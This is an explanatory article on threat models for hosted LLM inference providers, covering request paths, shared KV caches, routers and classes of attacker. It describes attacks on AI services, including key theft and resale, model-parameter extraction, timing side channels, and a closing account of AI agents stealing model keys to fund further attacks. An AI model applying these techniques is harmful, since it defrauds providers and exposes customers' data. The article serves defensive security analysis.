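# Threat models for hosted LLM inference providers

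## What is a hosted inference provider, and what happens to a request inside it?

A hosted inference provider is a company that runs large language models on its own or rented hardware and sells access to them over an API, an interface through which one program calls another. The customer's software sends text, called the prompt, and gets back the model's answer. The provider may or may not have trained the model. Its customers, also called tenants, usually share machines, so a law firm's search tool and another customer's chatbot can use the same processor at the same time.

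A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are billions of numbers that store what it learned in training and stay fixed while it runs. Inference is running the model on new input. The serving layer is everything between the request and the answer: the gateway that lets requests in, the scheduler, the inference engine (software such as vLLM or SGLang, which loads the weights and generates tokens), the caches, the logs, and the administrative systems, or control plane. Every part handles customers' text or controls something that does, and people attack this layer. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), HD Moore of the security firm Dragos reported seeding two million prompts with canaries, unique fake secrets that no legitimate system would use, and finding three provider breaches.

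### Kinds of provider

The plainest case is a developer's own API. OpenAI or Anthropic trains a model, serves it and answers for both.

Cloud platforms also host closed models, whose weights the developer doesn't release publicly. Similar offers can differ in which company handles the prompts, and therefore in whose staff could read them. On Amazon Bedrock, according to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon copies the developer's model and inference software into accounts run by its own Bedrock team. The developer can't access those accounts, so it sees no logs, prompts or answers. Microsoft Foundry sells Anthropic's Claude models, but Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* names Anthropic as the operator of the inference and the data processor, even in the version that runs on Azure. In a second version, Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports, Anthropic's own infrastructure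 processes the prompts, possibly outside Azure. According to a reply on Microsoft Q&A, the company's support forum, Microsoft managed identity, billing and the API for this second version before general release, while Anthropic handled the text.

Anyone can download open weights, so several companies can host the same model. One such host, Together AI, runs a shared pool of GPUs, the parallel processors on which models run. It sends each request to whichever GPU has capacity and charges the customer per token. It also rents out dedicated endpoints, which are GPUs reserved for one customer at an hourly price, and dedicated containers, where the customer also supplies the inference code. In a dedicated deployment, no other customers share the GPU, but the provider still operates the hardware.

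An aggregator, or router, offers one API and forwards each request to one of many providers. OpenRouter, a large aggregator, handles roughly 25 trillion tokens a day, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026). A reseller sells access to a model that somebody else runs. *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* (UA.News) reports that some US hosts in Moore's experiment resold a Chinese laboratory's models, so the same firm can host some models and resell others.

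### The path of a request

NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* gives the example of a travel app whose user asks for an itinerary for Orlando in August. The app puts standing instructions (the system prompt) before the user's request, adds the date and a list of local events, and submits everything as one prompt. In a business application, the added material might be a client's file that the user never typed. The prompt then passes through eight stages.

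1. Encrypted connection. The app opens a connection under TLS, the protocol that also protects web browsing, and sends the prompt and its API key through it. Eavesdroppers on the network see only scrambled data. Software at the provider's entrance decrypts the request.

2. Gateway and API key. The gateway checks the key, a secret string that identifies the paying customer, and applies rate limits. No model has run yet, but the text is already readable. That matters in practice: the provider had rejected some of the requests stolen in Moore's experiment before the model started, UA.News reports, and Moore infers that somebody was copying data at the point of entry.

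3. Routing. Within one company, this means choosing a server. At an aggregator it means choosing another company. OpenRouter compares providers on effective price, speed, reliability and a few other measures, then picks at random with the better ones weighted more heavily. If the request fails, it goes to one of the remaining providers, unless the customer has switched that off. *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, a 2026 paper on such routers, *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), describes the handover: the router picks an account it holds with the chosen provider, attaches that account's credential and forwards the request. Stages 1 to 3 then start again at the next company.

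4. Queue. The request waits until the engine has room. The engine sits between the web-facing software and the GPU code, and *LLM-Emu* (2026) lists admission, scheduling, memory management and output processing among its jobs.

5. Prefill. The engine processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. Along the way it computes a key and a value for every token at every layer of the model. Keys let later tokens find the relevant earlier ones, and values hold what they retrieve. The engine stores both in the KV cache so that it need not compute them again.

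6. Decode. The engine generates the rest of the answer one token at a time. Each step reads the weights and the KV cache, and adds the newest token's key and value to the cache.

7. Streaming. Most chat services send tokens on as they appear. The delay between sending the request and receiving the first token is the time to first token, or TTFT.

8. Records. The provider counts tokens for the bill, and it may keep the prompt and answer for debugging or abuse monitoring. Zero data retention (ZDR) is a commitment not to store them after processing, usually with exceptions; in AWS's *Data retention* it means that AWS writes no request or response data to durable storage.

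### Why sharing the hardware is cheap

Processing requests together helps mainly during decode, because each step reads all the model's weights from the GPU's memory but generates only one token per request. If forty requests share a step, the GPU reads the weights once for all forty. *GAUSS* (Bharadwaj, Mallick et al., 2026), a model of serving performance from Microsoft, describes prefill as compute-bound, since arithmetic limits its speed, and decode as memory-bound, since the arithmetic units spend much of the time waiting for data.

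Some round numbers, chosen for illustration, give the size of the effect. Suppose the weights occupy 35 gigabytes and the memory delivers 3.5 terabytes a second. A step then takes at least 10 milliseconds, and a customer alone on the GPU gets at most 100 tokens a second. Forty requests in a batch could get up to 4,000 between them, less whatever time it takes to read their separate KV caches. Bharadwaj and colleagues write the time for one step as

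d = p + q·(C/B) + r·B

where B is the number of requests in the batch, C is the total context they hold, and p, q and r are constants measured for a given engine and GPU. Dividing by B gives the time per token. If the average context stays the same, every part of that except r shrinks as the batch grows.

Together AI does the same calculation in dollars. An H100 GPU at $3 an hour costs $72 a day, and the shared service in its example costs $1 per million tokens, so reserving a GPU is cheaper only above about 72 million tokens a day, counting both prompts and answers. That averages about 830 tokens a second over the full day. The combined traffic of many customers can sustain that rate, but a chatbot used mainly during office hours is unlikely to.

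Answers differ in length, which makes it harder to keep the batch full. Older systems held a batch until its slowest request had finished. With continuous batching, a finished request leaves after any token step and a waiting one takes its place, so the set of tenants on a GPU can change many times a second. Memory usually limits the batch size, since each request's KV cache takes up space in proportion to the request's length. vLLM splits the cache into fixed-size blocks and finds them through a lookup table. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) explains that this technique also lets several requests use the same block.

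Prefix caching works because a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts that begin identically therefore have identical cache entries until they differ. All the travel app's prompts open with the same 30 tokens of instructions, so the engine can compute those entries once for everybody. For longer prompts the saving is large. If the first c of a prompt's s tokens are cached and the engine processes the rest in chunks of Δ tokens, Bharadwaj and colleagues count (s − c)/Δ chunks, rounded up. With 500-token chunks, an 8,000-token prompt takes sixteen chunks if nothing is cached and two if the first 7,000 tokens are. The customer receives the first token sooner when more of the prompt is cached, so response timing can reveal what other customers have sent.

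TTFT is the wait in the queue plus the prefill time (and, for a distant customer, the network delay). Treating admission as a single queue with random arrivals, Bharadwaj and colleagues give the average wait as

E[W] = λ·E[S²] / (2(1 − ρ))

where λ is the rate at which requests arrive, S is the time each one takes to serve, and ρ is the load as a share of capacity. Going from 80 to 95 percent load makes the average wait nearly five times as long. Service time enters squared, so a few very long prompts hold up everyone behind them. Together AI warns customers of its shared pool that TTFT at peak times may be two to three times the average.

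### Where the prompt is readable

TLS protects a prompt only between two machines, and each party that handles the request decrypts it. If the travel app's request goes through an aggregator, a reseller and then a host, all three companies hold the text. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* points out that a router working as designed can also read the model's answer and the input and output of every tool the model uses. Resellers on one inference marketplace could view and keep customers' prompts through the ordinary logging functions, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*.

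Customers cannot easily tell how many parties can read their requests. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) notes that gateway users don't see how the gateway routes their requests or which upstream model it selects.

Inside the host, the text is readable at the gateway and in the engine's ordinary memory. Converting it into tokens doesn't hide it, because anyone with the model's vocabulary can convert it back. GPU memory then holds the KV cache, which looks like meaningless numbers but carries the content. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with two test users, Alice and Bob. When a compromised engine used Alice's cache for Bob's request, the answer greeted Bob as Alice. The cache can also leave the GPU. Some systems run prefill and decode on different machines and send the cache between them, which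 adds overhead that *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) discusses. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) covers storing caches on solid-state drives so that the engine doesn't have to reprocess a session's history at every turn. An inventory of where customer data is stored or sent therefore has to include those drives and that network link as well as the logs.

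Providers have reasons to want readable prompts. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) argues that the serving platform is a good place to stop abuse because it has access to everything and can filter harmful content. The main technical alternative to giving the provider readable prompts is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading its memory. It is combined with attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement identifying the code running there.

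### The vocabulary of threat modelling

A threat model sets out what somebody wants to protect, against whom, and on what assumptions. The things to protect, called assets, include a provider's prompts and answers, customers' API keys, its own credentials with other providers, any secret weights, and computing time. An intruder may want credentials or computing time rather than prompts. Microsoft (2026), writing about attacks on AI infrastructure, lists both intercepting provider credentials and installing a cryptocurrency miner.

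It helps to describe attackers by their access, because "a hacker" is too vague to plan against. "A tenant with an ordinary API key who can time responses" and "an administrator who can read the host's memory" are specific enough. A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parties or components that do not fully trust each other. The gateway is one, and so is every handover between an aggregator and a host.

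Harm can be defined as the loss of any of four properties. Confidentiality means that only the intended parties read the data. Integrity means that nobody alters the prompt, the model or the answer without authority. Availability means that the service responds in useful time, and accountability means that somebody can establish afterwards what happened and who did it. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) instead uses STRIDE, an older checklist that covers much the same harms from the attacker's side (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege). A threat model limited to confidentiality would miss many of these harms. For example, *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes a gateway that substitutes a cheaper model and invents the usage figures while returning a normal-looking response, so the customer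 pays for something it didn't get even though no secret leaks.

Shi and colleagues built a system to keep users' data apart and state two threat models for it. The basic model assumes that outside attackers can take over the serving software, but that the operating system and the hypervisor (the layer that separates virtual machines) are trustworthy. The stronger model trusts neither, so that it also covers an administrator who collects prompts for training, and it requires confidential-computing hardware. Both models exclude side channels (such as timing), denial of service and the correctness of answers, so a provider could still have all three problems even if the system works as promised.

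A common assumption is that the operator is "honest but curious", meaning that it follows the protocol but reads whatever it can. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) defends this assumption on economic grounds, since customers would leave a cloud provider they caught tampering. The argument is reasonable for a large cloud provider with a reputation to lose. It is much weaker for an intermediary whose routing customers cannot observe, because it depends on someone detecting the tampering.

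A threat model's assumptions should also include technical settings, so that operators can quickly compare them with their own configuration. The attacker in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) is a tenant with only public API access who slows down other tenants by crowding the GPU's memory. The paper specifies a default vLLM installation with a shared KV cache pool, first-come-first-served admission and no per-tenant quotas. Strict quotas or fair queuing would weaken the attack, according to the paper.

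## How does a provider differ from a model developer as a target?

A developer of closed models has a file worth stealing, the model's weights. A provider that hosts only open weights has no such file, but its customers' text constantly passes through its machines. The table compares these two cases, though many companies combine them.

| Asset | Developer of a closed model | Host of open weights |
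|---|---|---|
| Weights | The costliest thing it owns, in one file that a thief could run without limits | Nothing to steal, since anyone can download them |
| Training data and research secrets | Valuable, and spread across code, documents and people's heads | Few, mostly know-how about fast serving |
| Customers' prompts and answers | As large a risk as its API business | The main thing a thief would want |
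| Credentials inside prompts | Same as for prompts | Each one may open a customer's other systems |
| API keys | Customers' keys | Customers' keys, and its own keys with any company whose models it resells |
| Spare computing capacity | Large training clusters | The GPUs it rents out, which are its whole business |
| Integrity of answers | Tampering during training affects every copy of the model | Tampering affects everyone the host serves |
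| Uptime | Customers may have no close substitute | Customers can often switch to another host of the same model |

### Why developers worry most about weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, makes the standard case for protecting model weights. Training a leading model takes computing power, data and unpublished improvements in method. The report cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Somebody who copies the weights skips the training and needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. RAND puts the cost of running it at under $5 per million tokens. The thief can also run the model without restrictions or monitoring, so RAND treats theft as a possible national security problem as well as a commercial one.

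RAND also had a practical reason, which is that weights are relatively easy to defend. They can take up terabytes, so a company has a fair chance of noticing or blocking a copy, and most people who use a model never need to read the whole file. The architecture is harder to protect because an engineer can memorize it.

The report lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's firm. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 5 is for a company that a state has made a priority target. Companies don't publish their levels, but the speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, which covers organised criminals and insiders.

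RAND has since extended the framework to research secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) covers the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. According to the report, such improvements halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a stolen technique could save a competitor years. The report lists 44 ways to obtain these secrets, including casual conversations and conference talks, and mainly recommends compartmentalisation, so that few people know any secret in full. A developer following both reports has to protect its staff's knowledge as well as its model weights.

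Neither report is much use to a provider that hosts open-weight models. RAND's 2024 report excluded public models because securing one copy is pointless when anyone can get another. Its chapter on scope also set aside integrity, availability and misuse of legitimate APIs, and didn't mention customers' prompts. Those limits were reasonable for a report about weight theft, but a host that borrowed a developer's threat model would end up protecting weights that are already public.

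### What a host can lose

The size of model weights helps protect them from theft, but prompts lack this protection. At 100 megabits a second, copying a two-terabyte model takes about 44 hours, while copying a thousand 40-character access keys from prompts takes about three milliseconds. A monitor that watches for large transfers would miss the keys.

Thieves can also use stolen credentials immediately. According to Cybernews, thieves in Moore's canary study tested some of the planted Amazon keys within hours and then used them for tens of thousands of requests. A customer that learns of such a theft can cancel its keys, but it has no similar remedy for stolen source code or a client's medical history.

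Customers' API keys are worth money because they can be used to buy computing time. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes "transfer stations", which are services that resell access to models. In some of its cases, attackers found exposed credentials and connected them to a transfer station within minutes, and the charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone stopped them.

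A host doesn't need to keep an open model's weights secret, but it still needs to protect integrity by making sure that it is running the right model and that nobody alters the answers before they reach the customer. If the customer is a software agent that runs commands on the model's advice, altering an answer can change which commands the agent runs.

Downtime probably hurts the host more than its customers. *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, by Walker, OpenRouter's head of insights, reports that in samples of 60 million OpenRouter requests from early October 2026, 92.8 percent succeeded at the first provider tried and 96.9 percent after automatic switching to another provider. During one capacity shortage, some providers completed as few as 18 percent of attempts, while 97.3 percent of requests through OpenRouter still succeeded. Customers have this protection only while the router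 is running.

### Companies that are a bit of both

A cloud company that hosts another firm's closed model also has to protect the model's weights from theft. For a model on Amazon Bedrock, for example, a thief could target the weights at either Amazon or the developer. RAND addressed its advice to AI developers, but a developer's precautions can't protect a copy that another firm holds. That copy is also hard to isolate because, as RAND points out, a commercial model has to stay online to answer requests.

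Even a provider that hosts only open-weight models may have private weights to protect, because customers may pay to train those models further on their own documents. The result is often an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the engine applies on top of the original model. *AI/ML Services Attack Surface*, a chapter of the online security course Attacking Cloud Service Providers, describes research on Google's Vertex AI platform. The platform's console didn't let users export large language models, but one of the platform's service accounts could read the storage that held the adapters. An adapter is usually far smaller than the full model, so its size does much less to hinder theft.

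Developers with busy APIs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have to defend the targets in both columns of the table. The defenses overlap only partly. For example, limiting the rate of outgoing data makes weights harder to steal but does almost nothing to protect the keys in customers' prompts.

### Traffic, concentration and price

OpenRouter handled 790 trillion tokens in October 2026, or about 25 trillion a day, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). The monthly total was nearly 25 times January's. In August, OpenRouter (2026) had reported more than 10 trillion tokens a day from over 10 million developers and companies. The payments company Stripe completed its purchase of OpenRouter on 10 November (IT之家, *全球最大 AI 聚合平台 OpenRouter 正式并入 Stripe*, 2026). Six days later, Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open weights,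 moved its language-model requests from its own router to OpenRouter's, which chooses among more than 80 providers (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces*, 2026).

Routing has become more concentrated while hosting has spread out. Walker counts 1,342 active endpoints (combinations of a model and a provider), up from about 330 at the start of the year. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* reports that DeepSeek processed 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in a single week, and that more than 40 providers offer its current Flash model. An intruder at the router could see far more of this traffic than an intruder at one host, who would see only a small part.

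Even a small part is a lot of text. Miller found that OpenRouter had been sending 40 to 75 billion tokens a day to Phala, one of three hosts it disconnected after Moore's study. At RAND's rate of four tokens to three words, that is at least 30 billion words a day. Much of it must be repetition, because agents resend their whole history at every step.

Agents now produce most of the traffic. Keys that OpenRouter classes as agentic accounted for 76 percent of its October tokens, against 8 percent a year earlier. A coding agent reads files and runs tools, and whatever it reads can end up in the next prompt, including source code and live passwords. Since the agent resends its history, a password that it reads early in a session leaves the customer's machine again and again. If a fraction f of requests goes to a compromised host and a session makes n requests, the chance that at least one lands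 there is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

provided the router chooses independently each time. Phala's 75 billion tokens on its busiest days were about 0.3 percent of OpenRouter's traffic. With f at 0.3 percent and a hundred requests, the chance is about 26 percent. Real sessions should do better than that, because a router saves money by returning to a host that has already cached the history. If it always returns to the same one, the chance falls back to 0.3 percent. But when a router spreads a session around, a host's share of traffic badly understates the share of sessions it sees.

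Competition on price gives hosts little reason to spend on security that customers can't see. Walker reports that the average price on OpenRouter fell from $0.77 per million tokens in January 2025 to $0.14 in late September 2026. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) counted 732 changes to listed prices in 90 days, 709 of them on open-weight models. OpenRouter's default routing adds up the price after cache discounts, the cost of waiting and the cost of retries, but doesn't include security. Customers can insist on endpoints that promise zero data retention. A host can also lose its place on the platform over a breach, as Phala did, but only if somebody finds the breach. Hosts also compete on how much of their traffic they serve from cache, which encourages the kind of sharing that timing attacks exploit.

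Many hosts also run the same open-source engines. NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Google and Meta are among the founders of a consortium that will help steer SGLang, one of these engines, according to NewsBreak's *LMSYS Org Forms SGLang Consortium with NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Meta* (2026). With that much engineering behind it, SGLang may well become safer than anything a small host could write, but a flaw in it can expose many companies at once. Miller reports that an attacker used one such flaw against the host NEAR AI in November.

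When something goes wrong, it can be hard to tell who is responsible. A developer can call a model with a Hugging Face account, through a router that Stripe owns, on a host the developer has never heard of. OpenRouter responded to Moore's findings in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It said that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself, and that it had notified every customer who might be affected and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints. Because it had the customer relationship, OpenRouter had to explain failures on machines it didn't run, while some of the affected hosts had published nothing.

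### Is this just ordinary cloud security?

As a target, a provider arguably resembles a cloud host more than a model developer. The course Attacking Cloud Service Providers describes a managed AI platform as "multi-tenant compute with a thin AI veneer". Its best example is SAP AI Core, where researchers started with a training job, which any customer may run, and ended with access to other customers' cloud credentials. Only the training job was specific to AI, and the rest of the attack relied on weak isolation between containers and on internal services that gave access to anyone who could reach them.

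The November incidents mostly fit this view. NEAR AI had not set a password on an administrative route, and the attack on Phala went through a monitoring dashboard. Any competent cloud audit should check for both problems. A host that hasn't done such an audit should do one before turning to more unusual attacks.

According to the course, the only new risk is that some model files run code when a server loads them, so accepting a customer's model can mean running the customer's code. This is a serious risk for platforms that accept uploads, but less so for a host that offers a fixed list of open models and receives only text from its tenants. The safetensors format removes the risk from the weights themselves.

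Hosted email already had the problem of readable text, and code-hosting sites already had both readable text and stray passwords, although agents have made the problem of stray passwords much worse.

One difference seems to be how closely tenants share a machine. A cloud company that rents out virtual machines puts a hypervisor between its customers, whereas tenants of an inference engine share GPU steps and sometimes cached work. An auditor could find every virtual machine properly isolated and still miss a leak inside the engine.

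Customers also can't easily check what they bought from a provider. Someone who stores a file in the cloud can compare its checksum, a short fingerprint of the contents, when it comes back. But a language model can give two different answers to the same prompt even when it is working correctly, so a customer can't tell from one poor answer whether the host swapped the model.

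## Who attacks inference providers, and what do they want?

Inference providers face nine classes of attackers, which differ mainly in the access they start with. The table lists each class's goal, its cost and the stages of a request it can reach. One party can belong to several classes. For example, a reseller of model access may also steal keys.

| Attacker | Starts with | Wants | Cost | Stages within reach |
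|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying tenant | An ordinary account | Other tenants' prompts, or to slow them down | The price of its own tokens | Queue, prefill and decode, through shared hardware |
| Key thief | Somebody else's API key or cloud login | Free computing time, to use or sell | Very little, since programs can search for leaked keys | The same as the victim, sometimes including the victim's logs |
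| Outside intruder | A server exposed to the internet | Credentials, prompts or computing time | From an automated scan to weeks of skilled work | Whatever the breached machine handles |
| Supply-chain attacker | Control of software or a service that providers use | Credentials from many companies at once | The effort of breaching one supplier | Every stage where the software runs |
| Intermediary | A place in the request's path | Data, or a bigger margin | Almost nothing extra | Its own gateway, routing, streaming and records |
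| Operator or insider | Administrative access | Training data, saleable secrets, or nothing in particular | Low, apart from the risk of discovery | All of them |
| Network observer | A view of the encrypted traffic | The topic of a conversation | Low on shared Wi-Fi, high at an internet provider | Connection and streaming, but only packet sizes and times |
| State | Hacking teams, or legal power over a company | Intelligence | High, but affordable for a state | Any stage by intrusion; by legal order, whatever the company can read |
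| Model copier | One account or thousands | A closed model's abilities | The price of the answers | The answers it receives |

### Customers as attackers

A provider can't keep out an attacker who signs up as a paying tenant, because its business is running strangers' prompts. Such a tenant can try to infer other customers' prompts from response times, or use up the GPU memory those customers need. The public cases, including the one at SAP AI Core, are demonstrations by researchers. A malicious tenant would look much like a customer with an odd workload, so the lack of known malicious cases is only weak evidence that there have been none.

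A customer can also copy a closed model, usually by distillation, which means collecting many of the model's answers and training another model to imitate them. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a limit on each account would rarely be reached. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this improved the companies' own models.

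A more exact kind of copying recovers some of the model's parameters. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of h numbers by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A full list of scores may have 100,000 entries, but the lists all lie in a space of h dimensions, whatever the prompts were. Someone who can reconstruct more than h of these lists can work out h, and then the matrix up to a change of coordinates. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this to two small OpenAI models for under $20 in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They recovered only one layer, which can't be used as a model on its own. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

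Both kinds of copying concern developers of closed models and the cloud companies that host those models for them. A provider that hosts only open-weight models can leave both kinds out of its threat model.

### What GreyNoise's scans show

Attackers who want free computing time first have to find a way in. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, set up decoys resembling servers that run Ollama, a program for hosting open models. The decoys recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, 80,469 of them from two internet addresses. Over eleven days starting on 28 December 2025, requests from those two addresses targeted at least 73 model endpoints, in both OpenAI's and Google's formats. According to GreyNoise, the attackers were looking for misconfigured proxies that might leak access to commercial models. If a company puts its paid API key behind such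 a proxy and doesn't require a login, anyone who finds the proxy can use the models at the company's expense.

The most common test prompt was "hi", which the decoys received 32,716 times. The next most common asked how many states there are in the United States, and another asked for the number of r's in "strawberry". Innocuous prompts like these show whether a real model is answering, and give some idea of which one, without raising suspicion.

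GreyNoise concluded that a professional was building a list of targets, mainly because the two addresses had previously been used in attempts to exploit more than 200 known software flaws. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, reported the same question in other decoys' logs and thought the senders wanted open models to use, not necessarily to exploit. The two explanations are compatible, and the scans can't settle the question because a decoy has no paid model behind it. The scans also don't show that any real proxy leaked or that the scanner wanted customers' prompts. Traffic that looks hostile can also be harmless. GreyNoise thought a second campaign in the same data probably came from security researchers or bug hunters.

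Other decoys do show what some visitors want. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes attackers who used exposed AI endpoints to run their own hacking agents against third parties, at the endpoint owner's expense. Zenity has a commercial interest because it sells protection against this, but its decoys recorded attackers using the endpoints as well as scanning them. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that intruders installed a cryptocurrency miner.

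### Stolen access and its resale

LLMjacking is the use of stolen credentials to run models at somebody else's expense. The name dates from *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), which described a case for the cloud security company Sysdig. Attackers had taken cloud credentials from a server with a known flaw in its web software. Their script checked credentials for ten AI services, including OpenAI, Amazon Bedrock and OpenRouter. It tested what each credential allowed without running real queries, and checked whether the account logged model use.

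Brucato also found signs of a reverse proxy, a program that puts many accounts behind one address so that a thief can sell access without handing over the keys. The proxy's developers said it wouldn't use any AWS key with logging turned on, supposedly for privacy. Logging therefore makes a customer's key less attractive to this kind of thief, though it also creates another store of prompts to protect.

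Brucato's estimate of the possible damage was

500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080 a day

The quota was 500,000 tokens a minute, the average price was $0.016 per thousand tokens, and the attacker could use four regions. The figure is a ceiling that assumes the attacker exhausts the quota day and night, and no victim in the report received such a bill. Later in 2024, Sysdig raised the figure to over $100,000 for a more expensive model. By then, attackers were also trying to enable models the account's owner had never used. Some buyers had been banned by an AI service or were in sanctioned countries, so the trade doesn't depend only on low prices.

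The best-documented group is Storm-2139, which Microsoft sued in December 2024. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group collected customers' credentials from public sources, used them to get into the customers' AI accounts, and resold the access with instructions for making prohibited content. Microsoft divides the members into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users. A court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, after which some members began blaming one another.

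Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) names four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images with the Azure OpenAI Service, including sexual images of celebrities. Three of the unnamed users apparently broke no content rules, which suggests that they just wanted the service. The complaint mentions a reverse proxy with the same name as the one in Brucato's report. These are one party's allegations, but they are detailed and describe a division of labour that later investigators found elsewhere.

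The sums have grown since. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled this year. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), some of the victims ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a day, and the largest bills reached $1 million. One group breaks into companies, and another sells the stolen access by subscription through "LLM Mixers", which resemble the transfer stations Unit 42 described. A mixer called Jet Night charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models. One of Jet Night's suppliers made over 500,000 calls in less than eight hours and left the victim owing nearly $1 million.

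That is almost $2 a call, which suggests long prompts of the kind agents send. Paying for those eight hours would take more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions at $60, so Google seems right that Jet Night can make money only with stolen keys. The service has had several outages, probably when victims cancelled their keys.

Besides leaving the provider with an unpaid bill, a thief with a stolen key takes capacity from other customers and can lock the victim out by using up their quota. Any abuse appears under the victim's name. The thief can also try everything a paying tenant can, without giving a real identity or paying for tokens. Setting a spending limit on each key and watching for newly enabled models would catch many of these cases early, although thieves often test a key with requests too small to trigger an alert.

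### Intruders and suppliers

An outside intruder starts with no account. The strongest evidence for such intruders is the three provider breaches that Moore's canaries exposed. In the worst of these, Cybernews reports, thieves stole a couple of hundred of the planted Amazon keys. Real customers' prompts went through the same systems, so the thieves almost certainly copied those too.

Attackers often get in by ordinary means. Chainstack, a company that hosts blockchain servers, left a monitoring dashboard on the internet with its default administrator password, according to The Block. An intruder used the dashboard to enter a development system on 26 October 2026 and found machine credentials there. Three days later, the intruder used those credentials to reach production, and exposed customers' names, emails and password hashes. Chainstack isn't an inference host, but Phala's attackers also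 got in through a monitoring dashboard.

A supply-chain attacker breaches one supplier to reach its customers. In the case closest to inference, malicious releases of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, collected cloud and model credentials from the machines that installed them. Some supply-chain attackers are state groups. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, links several recent compromises of npm libraries, which many developers build into their software, to a North Korean group. One compromised library could let an intruder into many otherwise unconnected hosts.

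### Parties that can already read the traffic

Intermediaries and operators don't need to break in because they already have access. The resellers in Moore's study could read prompts in their ordinary logs, though this access alone doesn't prove a bad motive.

The study's evidence about operators is similar. Some prompts sent to US hosts went on to Chinese AI companies, and one planted link turned up in a company's internal chat in China. Somebody there had evidently seen the prompt or a copy of it, but the link doesn't show whether that person was curious, careless or following instructions. An employee who wanted to sell customers' text could get it through the same access, and might leave no trace that customers could see.

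A network observer can't decrypt the prompt but can see the size and timing of the encrypted packets that carry the answer. Microsoft used these to guess conversation topics in an attack it named Whisper Leak. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025) gives a success rate above 98 percent in tests on models from six companies. The attack was a laboratory proof of concept, and picking out one known topic is much easier than recovering a prompt. Whisper Leak would still help a government find out who was asking about a banned subject.

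States can also hack providers or issue them legal orders. In November 2026 Microsoft named four groups linked to China and two linked to North Korea that had used AI-driven hacking tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. Most of their known targets are not inference providers. A legal order can compel even an honest provider. In 2025 a US court made OpenAI keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, though the order came from a newspaper's copyright suit and was unrelated to spying.

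### When the attacker is an AI agent

ARTEX, the tool those groups used, is a framework for testing an organisation's defences by attacking them. A person sets the goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on GitHub on 26 July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), and criminals were using it within weeks. The developer closed the project in October, but by then there were more than 12,000 copies. ARTEX uses known techniques, but it makes attacks faster and reduces the skill they require. Microsoft found that in one case an agent went from searching GitHub for leaked secrets to stealing data in five minutes.

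Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes the most relevant campaign, which ran from 3 October to 5 November. ARTEX agents looked for exposed gateways and AI applications, took the model keys stored in them, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool. The pooled keys gave the agents access to the models they ran on, so each theft helped make further thefts possible. Amazon learned of this because the agents sent requests containing their working notes to Amazon decoys posing as model services. A decoy inference server may be a good way to catch such an agent, since an agent using stolen model access has to send its plans to the model it uses.

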